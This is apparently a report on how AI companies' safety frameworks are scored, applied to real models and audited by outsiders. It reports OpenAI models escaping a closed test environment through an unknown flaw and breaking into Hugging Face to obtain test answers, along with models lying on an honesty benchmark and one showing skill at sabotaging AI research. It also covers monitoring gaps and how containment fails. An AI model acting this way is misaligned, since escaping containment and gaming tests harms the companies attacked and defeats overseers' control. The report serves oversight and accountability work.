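xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, so the researchers could compare the wording.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams would test the safeguards | xAI "may" show vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications |
| Google DeepMind | New attack exercises and threat models will update the safety case | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
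| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold: substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Neither company explained these changes, according to Stelling and colleagues. The companies' practices may have stayed the same or even improved, and an old threshold may have been badly chosen. But an outsider who has only the old and new texts can't tell whether a change corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment. Companies can explain such changes, as Anthropic did at length when it weakened its pledge to pause.

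### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, only one of which is safety frameworks.

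Seven outside experts did the grading, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Each graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall | Reviewers' main reasons for the framework grade |
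|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | Most detailed thresholds and threat models, and a named officer in charge; retreated on pausing |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group; requirements may depend on rivals |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Sound security levels; no clear decision-maker and no audit |
| Meta | C− | D+ | Strong threat modelling; undisclosed thresholds; no board power over releases |
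| xAI | D | F | Some useful thresholds; no defined authority to apply them |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No published framework; some credit for safety teams |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

Reviewers were often more concerned about how long a framework would last than about its content. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their commitments. They were particularly worried by clauses that let a company relax its protections if competitors lack similar ones, because each company can then cite the others to justify doing so.

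Anthropic still received the best grade. A single letter grade can't show that a framework is both the most detailed available and weaker than its predecessor. The reviewers saw little value in thresholds that nobody has to apply. xAI published a framework and got a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud published none and got a D−.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and reward people who report flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

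The group divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a passage copied from the original text, and scored each company yes or no on every indicator. A yes required evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. The researchers did not use news reports or leaked documents.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was about 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the closing date, came last with 13.3%.

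Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven met none of the three indicators, and no company met all three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The second figure can't be right, because even if the other five companies each met two indicators, the average would be only 20.8%.

A score of zero may be unfair here, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues accept that some may have kept their commitments privately. But three companies met two of the three indicators based on public documents, so some disclosure seems possible without helping attackers.

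Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated sound and pictures was 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that generate them, so had nothing to mark. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company undermined it with another.

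The study therefore comes closer than SaferAI's to measuring companies' conduct, but it measures only the published evidence of that conduct. It also can't show that the commitments caused the conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 44.6%, and the researchers suspect that the promises were already a better fit for the first group's ordinary business.

### What each score would miss

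Suppose Larch's developer promises in its framework to test every new version, runs all the tests and publishes none of the results. Stelling and colleagues would give credit for the promise. Wang and colleagues would answer no for any commitment that required the tests, because they could find no evidence that the tests were run. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers would consider both the promise and the lack of published results, and each would decide which mattered more. If the developer instead published a good test report but no framework, SaferAI would have nothing to score.

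None of the outside reviewers could tell whether the companies' tests were any good. A company gets credit under SaferAI's criteria for describing a process, and the researchers acknowledge that the process may be poorly designed. Anthropic got 100% for stating how often it would test its models, although it had earlier lengthened the interval from three months to six. Naver, a South Korean company that had promised a test at least every three months, got 90%. A company can also get credit for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

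### How stable are the scores?

Scoring requires judgement even when the question is yes or no. Wang and colleagues first had two team members separately score all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the two agreed on 75.6% of them. If both had answered at random, saying yes about as often as the final scores do, they would have agreed on about half, so their actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and chose a final score, but a different team might have chosen differently in some cases.

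SaferAI has no comparable figure because its later readers reviewed existing scores instead of scoring the frameworks afresh. Its study also contains minor errors. It lists the score for internal audits promised by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, as 10%, 25% and 50% in different places in the text and tables. The difference would change G42's total by only about one point. The quotations and reasons behind the scores are public, so anyone who disagrees with a score can recalculate the result.

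The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. A C could mean that all the reviewers chose C, or that one chose A and another F.

The ranking depends more on how the dimensions are weighted than on any single score. If SaferAI's governance dimension had zero weight, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, Anthropic would have 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth. Cohere, a Canadian developer, would move ahead of Naver, which would be last with about 7%. The broad groups are therefore more trustworthy than the exact order. Stelling and colleagues rank Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas the institute puts Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit promises, of which Meta makes more,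 while other assessments also count work such as safety research.

### The scorers' own positions

The researchers disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then ranked third of twelve. That help could have raised G42's score even if nobody was biased, since a company advised by the people who set the criteria will probably address more of them. G42 still scored 24%, well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no such help as far as the researchers disclose.

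The Future of Life Institute's overall grades partly reflect its own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe, though a careful company could reasonably oppose such a ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they affect the overall grade but not the one for frameworks.

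The institute's framework grades also don't independently confirm SaferAI's scores, because the institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. But the grades cover newer documents. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. The institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

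### What the companies have answered

Companies have mostly answered reviewers' questions rather than responded to their scores. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai filled in the institute's survey in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had not done so since the first edition. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out their White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues report that all but Inflection responded.

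The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. That explains why a company might want a clause that depends on its competitors, but it does not make the clause easier to check. Stelling and colleagues think the companies may need a way to coordinate.

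Cohere's narrow list of risks leaves out self-replicating AI because, Cohere argues, research on how likely it is to cause harm lacks mature methods. The argument has some merit, but immature research is also a reason to keep looking for unknown risks, and no company scored above 10% for promising to do that.

### Does a high score predict safer conduct?

None of these studies shows that a better framework lowers risk. Stelling and colleagues call that link an assumption and suggest that later research compare companies' commitments with what they do.

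Eight companies have scores from both these reviewers and Wang and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). But the evidence of conduct is older than most of the frameworks, so it can't show that the frameworks improved anything. Both scores also depend on what companies publish, so a large company with many writers may do well on both without being safer.

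Scores match conduct in some cases but not others. xAI had both a low score, 16%, and poor conduct. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (a document like a system card), although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. The draft also contained thresholds for hacking skill that Grok 4 exceeded, and xAI left them out of its final framework, published the following month.

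OpenAI came second in SaferAI's study and first in the White House study, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought it led the field in assessing risks. In July 2026, weeks after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI model under test got into Hugging Face's systems while nobody was monitoring it. The institute's grade did not reflect this risk, but one of its written comments raised a related one. The institute noted that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's models only after the company had used them broadly itself, and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

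Counting such incidents would not by itself test the scores fairly. Companies with more capable models have more opportunities for a serious accident, and companies that disclose their failures, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations, will appear to fail more often. For a fair test, an outsider would have to look equally hard for failures at every company, including those that publish almost nothing.

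## What happened when the frameworks were applied to real models?

A framework's wording only starts to matter when a model nears a threshold and the company must decide what the text requires. This happened at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between August 2025 and September 2026, and outsiders could compare what each company had published with what it did next.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

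GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming agent released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks on large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases the rating on three tests. One consists of professional-level hacking puzzles, one measures how consistently the model exploits known kinds of flaws in web applications, and one requires it to carry out complete operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It scored 90% on the web application test, up from its predecessor's 87%, and passed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from 8. It passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

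OpenAI considers these results necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the imitation networks had no defenders watching for intruders. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its separate multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI therefore does not claim in the card to have definitive evidence that the model is High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman was less cautious in public, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

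The dispute was about one of several safeguards that the rating triggers. For "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm on its own initiative. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, said that OpenAI had deployed the model without them. OpenAI replied that they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without human direction. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a future version.

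The phrase "long-range autonomy", or something close to it, appears in several parts of OpenAI's framework, but not in the requirement itself.

| Part of the framework | What it provides | Role of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required at High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Not mentioned |
| Description of the risk, in the same row | A model that can get round sandboxes or monitoring could undermine every other protection | The danger arises "in conjunction with" it |
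| Entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment report for any model rated High or Critical in any category | The subject of the entry, but not stated as a condition |
| Arguments that can satisfy the requirement | Five possible claims, such as reliable oversight | Showing that the model lacks autonomy is one of the five |

OpenAI's reading has some support, because the words "in conjunction with" appear right beside the requirement and describe the danger that prompted it. But the reason for a rule is not automatically a condition for applying it. For example, a speed limit that a town lowers because children play on the street still applies at midnight.

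The list of acceptable arguments is stronger evidence against OpenAI. Under that list, the company can satisfy the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomy. If the requirement applied only to models with autonomy, the company could never use that argument for a model that needed the safeguards.

Both readings would let OpenAI use a model that lacks autonomy. The main practical difference is that the Midas Project's reading would require OpenAI to first write a report and show with tests that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI's own reading requires a report only if autonomy turns up. This matters because the company admits in the card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, such as a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according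 to a spokesperson, the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in those tests and internal experts had confirmed this.

OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking skill because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy well.

Some evidence in the card points the other way. OpenAI interprets the network results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research found it better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research in a simple simulation, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex could have run a whole attack unaided. OpenAI also monitored the model's work inside the company and saw little tendency to misbehave.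 But the monitors reviewed actions only afterwards, and OpenAI concedes that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

The company decided the question alone. Its Safety Advisory Group found the protections against hackers sufficient, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, appoints the group's members, and may act without consulting them. The framework lets the group decide whether a model is covered, but gives nobody outside the company a say in how to interpret a disputed sentence.

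Outsiders could argue about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, but they could not settle the question. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, so she is a party to the dispute. OpenAI stood by the release and said it was confident it had complied with the California law requiring it to follow its framework.

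OpenAI could have expressed either meaning in a few words. "Whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" would have expressed the Midas Project's reading. "If our published tests find long-range autonomy" would have expressed OpenAI's, and would also have required the company to have such tests. OpenAI says it noticed the ambiguity only recently, when one of the two readings had become burdensome. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI should have clarified the text before the release seems fair, even if OpenAI always intended its own reading.

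### Hugging Face and the definition of Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had escaped a closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the internet. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported soon afterwards that the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

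OpenAI's framework reserves its highest rating, Critical, for a model that meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that the model can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

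Several critics thought the July models had met the definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that they met it on a plain reading, since the system had worked alone for a weekend, tried different routes and chained several zero-day exploits. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not cross the threshold, the company needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

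The condition about exploits leaves a lot of room to deny that a model has met it. The text requires exploits at every level of severity and in "many" systems, and Johnston himself pointed out that the models might not have used the most serious kind of flaw, which gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. If the condition is read literally, a model could break into a bank, a hospital and a power company through moderately serious flaws and still not meet it.

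The condition about strategy strengthens the critics' case because it requires no minimum number of targets or level of severity. OpenAI could still question whether the attack was novel or the targets were hardened. It is unclear how new a strategy has to be. Arguing that the targets weren't hardened would be awkward for OpenAI, because one of them was its own test environment, which it had built to contain models with hacking skills.

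OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. In August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It was now looking at a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Since OpenAI later called Astra its first Critical model, neither of the July models can have received that rating. Its August and 1 September announcements do not explain why the attack did not meet the definition of Critical.

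The February dispute also resurfaced in a different form. Sol was rated High, and models that had reportedly operated on their own for days seemed to have long-range autonomy even on OpenAI's reading. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company could reply that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", a term the framework doesn't define. That reply would protect its record of compliance, but it would also show that the safeguard did not cover a dangerous activity.

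### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI did slow down after the incident, in several stages.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it again |
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release |
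| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

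These steps took time and money, but they did not halt development. Smaller training runs continued, and so did work on Astra that met the stricter controls. The framework did not strictly require a halt, because that requirement applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached it.

In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that rating. In August, when it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it tightened security and monitored all of the model's work with tools, but it did not formally rate Astra Critical until more than three weeks later. The announcement of that rating also declared the safeguards sufficient. Astra was therefore never officially Critical while officially lacking adequate protection, so the promise to halt never took effect.

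The framework tells staff to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. A careful developer might well proceed in this order. But the company chooses when to make the finding, and its strictest promise begins to apply only then. The company would lose that choice if the framework treated a model as Critical from the day staff could no longer rule that out.

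The promise also barely specifies what would end a halt. OpenAI's framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, because in 2025 the company expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update. On 18 August OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the framework, but the link in its announcement of 1 September still led to the version of April 2025. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, so it broke no promise, but it released a Critical model without a published Critical standard against which anyone could check the safeguards.

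OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also rebuilt the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the July break-in, adding security systems as bait to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. Without production safeguards, Sol took the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

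The improvement is large, but 91.5% still leaves about one request in twelve for the filters and monitors around the model to catch. Under OpenAI's framework, staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the announcement doesn't give the threshold for this one. Readers can therefore tell that Astra did better than Sol, but not whether it passed. A filter at 91.5% would have failed for the invented model Larch, because the developer had calculated beforehand that the filter needed 99.8%.

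The evidence for the rating shows how OpenAI interprets its own definition when it wants to be cautious. Its experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the model turned previously unknown flaws in each into working attacks. It also found two unknown flaws during a benchmark of 20 recent flaws. The definition uses the word "many", and this is a fairly small number of systems. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the rating follows the condition about exploits but doesn't mention severity. The company based the Critical rating on all the evidence together.

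This seems a sensible reading of a definition that is too strict if taken literally. It also makes OpenAI's silence about July harder to understand, because the July models had used unknown flaws against real systems and a real company, while Astra used such flaws in an assessment. There may be a good reason for the different ratings, such as the severity of the flaws, but nobody can judge it until OpenAI states it.

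Who makes these assessments is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. Readers can't settle this from the framework, because it makes leadership responsible for providing resources but doesn't require any particular team or number of staff.

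### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic changed the text of its framework, whereas OpenAI kept its text and argued about what it meant. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of promises that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would have certain safeguards in place or would pause. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment that any leading AI company had made. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the central promise to stop development when the company could not meet its own safety requirements.

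The change affects which breaches an outsider could detect. Under the old policy, the company would have been in breach if it continued developing a model that had crossed a threshold without its safeguards in place. Under the current policy, a late Risk Report or a missing board approval would be a breach, but neither depends on how dangerous the model is.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, justified the change by telling TIME magazine that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

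Karnofsky argues that the heavier the penalty a test triggers, the less anyone can trust the test. Suppose that three break-ins in the test of Larch would mean two weeks of work on the filter for its developer. The testers could report all three without much trouble. If the same result would close the business while its competitors carried on, everyone at the company would have a reason to question whether the third break-in counted.

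A company could respond by reducing the penalty or by giving the measurement to someone who would not bear the penalty. Anthropic reduced the penalty. Giving an outside assessor the final word on whether a model had crossed a threshold would have reduced the pressure and kept the promise. But it would not have answered Kaplan's objection, because an honest verdict would still have stopped only Anthropic.

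Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted this in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training a leading model costs billions, and that the investors and computing firms who pay for it will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to promote safety, they argued, would have to behave like its competitors to keep its funding.

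Gallagher also objects to the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to satisfy California's law shortly before it took effect. She describes this framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. Anthropic's detailed promises are therefore voluntary. Its legally binding promises are so vague that an auditor who checked the compliance document would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

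The critics and Anthropic disagree less about the pause than they seem to. Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, and Kaplan said nearly the same thing. They differ on the remedy: Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, while Gallagher wants minimum standards for every company, written by someone other than the companies.

A company that worries about its rivals can also keep a promise but attach conditions to it. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI judges the overall risk itself, but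 anyone can check whether it made the public admission. A promise to pause could carry similar conditions, so that outsiders would know when the company used its exception and which competitor it blamed.

Nobody in this dispute claims that Anthropic broke the version in force. The old promise was clear enough for everyone to notice when the company removed it, but nothing in it prevented the company from doing so before the promise became burdensome.

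### A number that anyone could check

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually exact rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

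The numerical limit made the failure easy to verify, since 71.9 is more than 50. If xAI had promised only not to release a model that "lies too often", the same score would not clearly have broken the promise. But the rule also needed to specify which models it covered, and xAI specified this only after it had a model that failed.

The 49% result is also a narrow pass that may mean little, because on a test of 1,000 independent questions, chance alone could move a result near 50% by about three points in either direction. A company that took the limit seriously would want a safety margin, like the one in the test of Larch.

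It was unclear which versions of a model Google's commitments covered. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

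A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, though Google's statements do not confirm it. If the further evaluations took place before the launch, Google may have kept its promise, because it had promised to run them but not to publish the results. Outsiders could see that the score had more than doubled, but not which model had produced it or what the tests had found.

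### Research speed and weapons knowledge

Thresholds for automated AI research often look the easiest to measure. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement is also partly numerical. The model must bring about an improvement as large as a new generation of models, for which OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example. It must do this in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example of the shorter time is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

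Suppose that Larch's developer needed 20 weeks for each generation in 2024 and now needs 8. It has become two and a half times as fast, but it has also bought more chips and hired more researchers. Larch's share of the gain depends on how long a generation would take today without it, which can only be estimated, not observed. Estimates of 16 weeks and 12 weeks could both be reasonable. If it would take 16 weeks, Larch has doubled the speed of research and would cross a threshold set at twofold acceleration, but if it would take 12, Larch has made research only one and a half times as fast and would not cross it.

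An outsider would have even less evidence, because public release dates do not show when work on a model began or how long the finished model waited for safety tests. The "several months" requirement also means that the company can confirm the result only after months of very rapid progress. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and offers an earlier alternative, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but identifying such an agent requires the judgement that the number was supposed to replace.

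OpenAI had to check GPT-5.3-Codex against only the lower threshold for self-improvement, which a model reaches if it is as useful as a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI ruled this out with two tests. In one, the model had to reproduce changes to OpenAI's internal code. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. It did about as well as its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on the other. The tests are realistic because they come from OpenAI's own work, but that also means nobody outside the company can repeat them.

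The threshold for weapons contains no number. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice who wants to create a known threat "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Applying this threshold requires a judgement about people as well as about the model. OpenAI nevertheless supports its rating with several tests that have published human results.

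| Test | Material | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 questions, adapted from an outside group's dataset | Median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates | All models below the median |
| Problems in virology experiments | 350 questions from the organisation SecureBio | Median expert score of 22.1% | All models above the median |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 52 procedures with three questions each | Warning level of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | Similar to two recent models |

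When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that caution is not mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The results were mixed, and the company continued to treat the model as High, as it had other models in the GPT-5 family.

An outsider could reproduce much more of this than of the measurement of research speed. SecureBio could put its questions to the model without relying on OpenAI's figures, and other biologists could adapt the public dataset in the same way. Two assessors should get nearly the same scores, but they might still disagree about whether a novice could use the answers, because someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail at steps that no written question covers.

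The number for research speed has the opposite problem, because two assessors would agree on how to calculate it but could not obtain the figures they need. A company could fix much of this by giving an assessor dated records of its training runs, and by writing down how fast it thinks research would have progressed without the model before it knows how fast research progressed with it.

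## Who can check a company's claims, and what happens if they are false?

An outsider who wants to know how fast research is moving inside an AI company needs dated training records, which only the company has. The company also holds the test logs, the release decisions and most of the other evidence behind its safety claims. An independent assessor is a person or body outside the company that examines such claims, but the company usually chooses the assessor and writes the terms of the assessment.

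### What an assessor needs

Suppose Larch's developer asks Osei to confirm that every version of Larch passed its filter test before customers could use it. She needs the release log, the raw test results, and a working copy of each version, because a published summary isn't enough to confirm this. She also needs to talk to the engineers, who know which entries in the log are unreliable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of leading AI companies should have broad access, including to the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of decisions, and staff for interviews. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits, led the work. To keep the most sensitive material on site, a company could show it to a few members of the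 audit team there or have an AI system summarise it for them. The summaries would need checking, since an auditor would otherwise be trusting a system much like the one under examination.

Reviewers need to know what to look for as well as have access. An accountant can trace a signature through a log but may not see why a test that gives a model only one attempt understates what it can do. A specialist in testing models would see that, but may never have checked whether a log is complete. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, therefore suggest pairing one of the four largest accounting firms with a firm that evaluates AI models.

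Osei must also be free to publish what she finds. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got access to the model's raw chain of thought, but under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post about the results that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Readers can't tell whether this requirement changed the post, but because of the disclosure they know that it could have.

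Osei's income should not depend on her verdict either. If the developer can consult several assessors and hire the most agreeable, the result will be biased even if every assessor is honest. If each of five assessors independently has a 20% chance of accepting a weak claim, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this. They also want assessors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Working without a fee solves only part of the problem, because an assessor who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

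The last requirement is a defined question. If the developer asks Osei whether Larch is "safe", she can't say what evidence would be enough. She could say with certainty whether the filter passed on 3 March, but that alone would tell the public very little. She and the developer should agree on the question before she sees any results and publish it with her answer, so that readers don't mistake a finding about one filter test for a verdict on the company.

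### Was the framework followed, and is it any good?

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy review, the outsider asks whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough given the danger. Lindqvist, the auditor who sampled thirty changes to Larch, was doing a compliance review. If he had asked whether the practice networks resemble real hospitals, he would have begun an adequacy review.

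The paper is about compliance reviews, and it offers three versions of differing ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Published documents and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily practice and technical systems |
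| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | Nothing is delayed | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

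The minimalist review would be of very little use to outsiders. A firm that read only the organisation chart at Larch's developer would have missed the new instructions that an engineer had logged as a spelling correction. Even if the firm had found them, the public would have learned only that a review had taken place.

A compliance review depends heavily on how the reviewer turns the framework into checks. For "The head of security will sign the decision within five working days", the reviewer can check that every release in the log has her signature and a date no more than five working days after the decision was due. "We will apply appropriate safeguards" can't be checked until somebody decides what "appropriate" means. If the company decides during the review, it can choose a definition that its safeguards already meet. If the reviewer decides, the reviewer is judging whether the safeguards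 are adequate rather than whether the company followed its framework.

Compliance reviews still have practical benefits. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers. And a review can reassure competitors that a company is keeping its promises. Because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals release, that reassurance would give them less excuse to relax their own promises.

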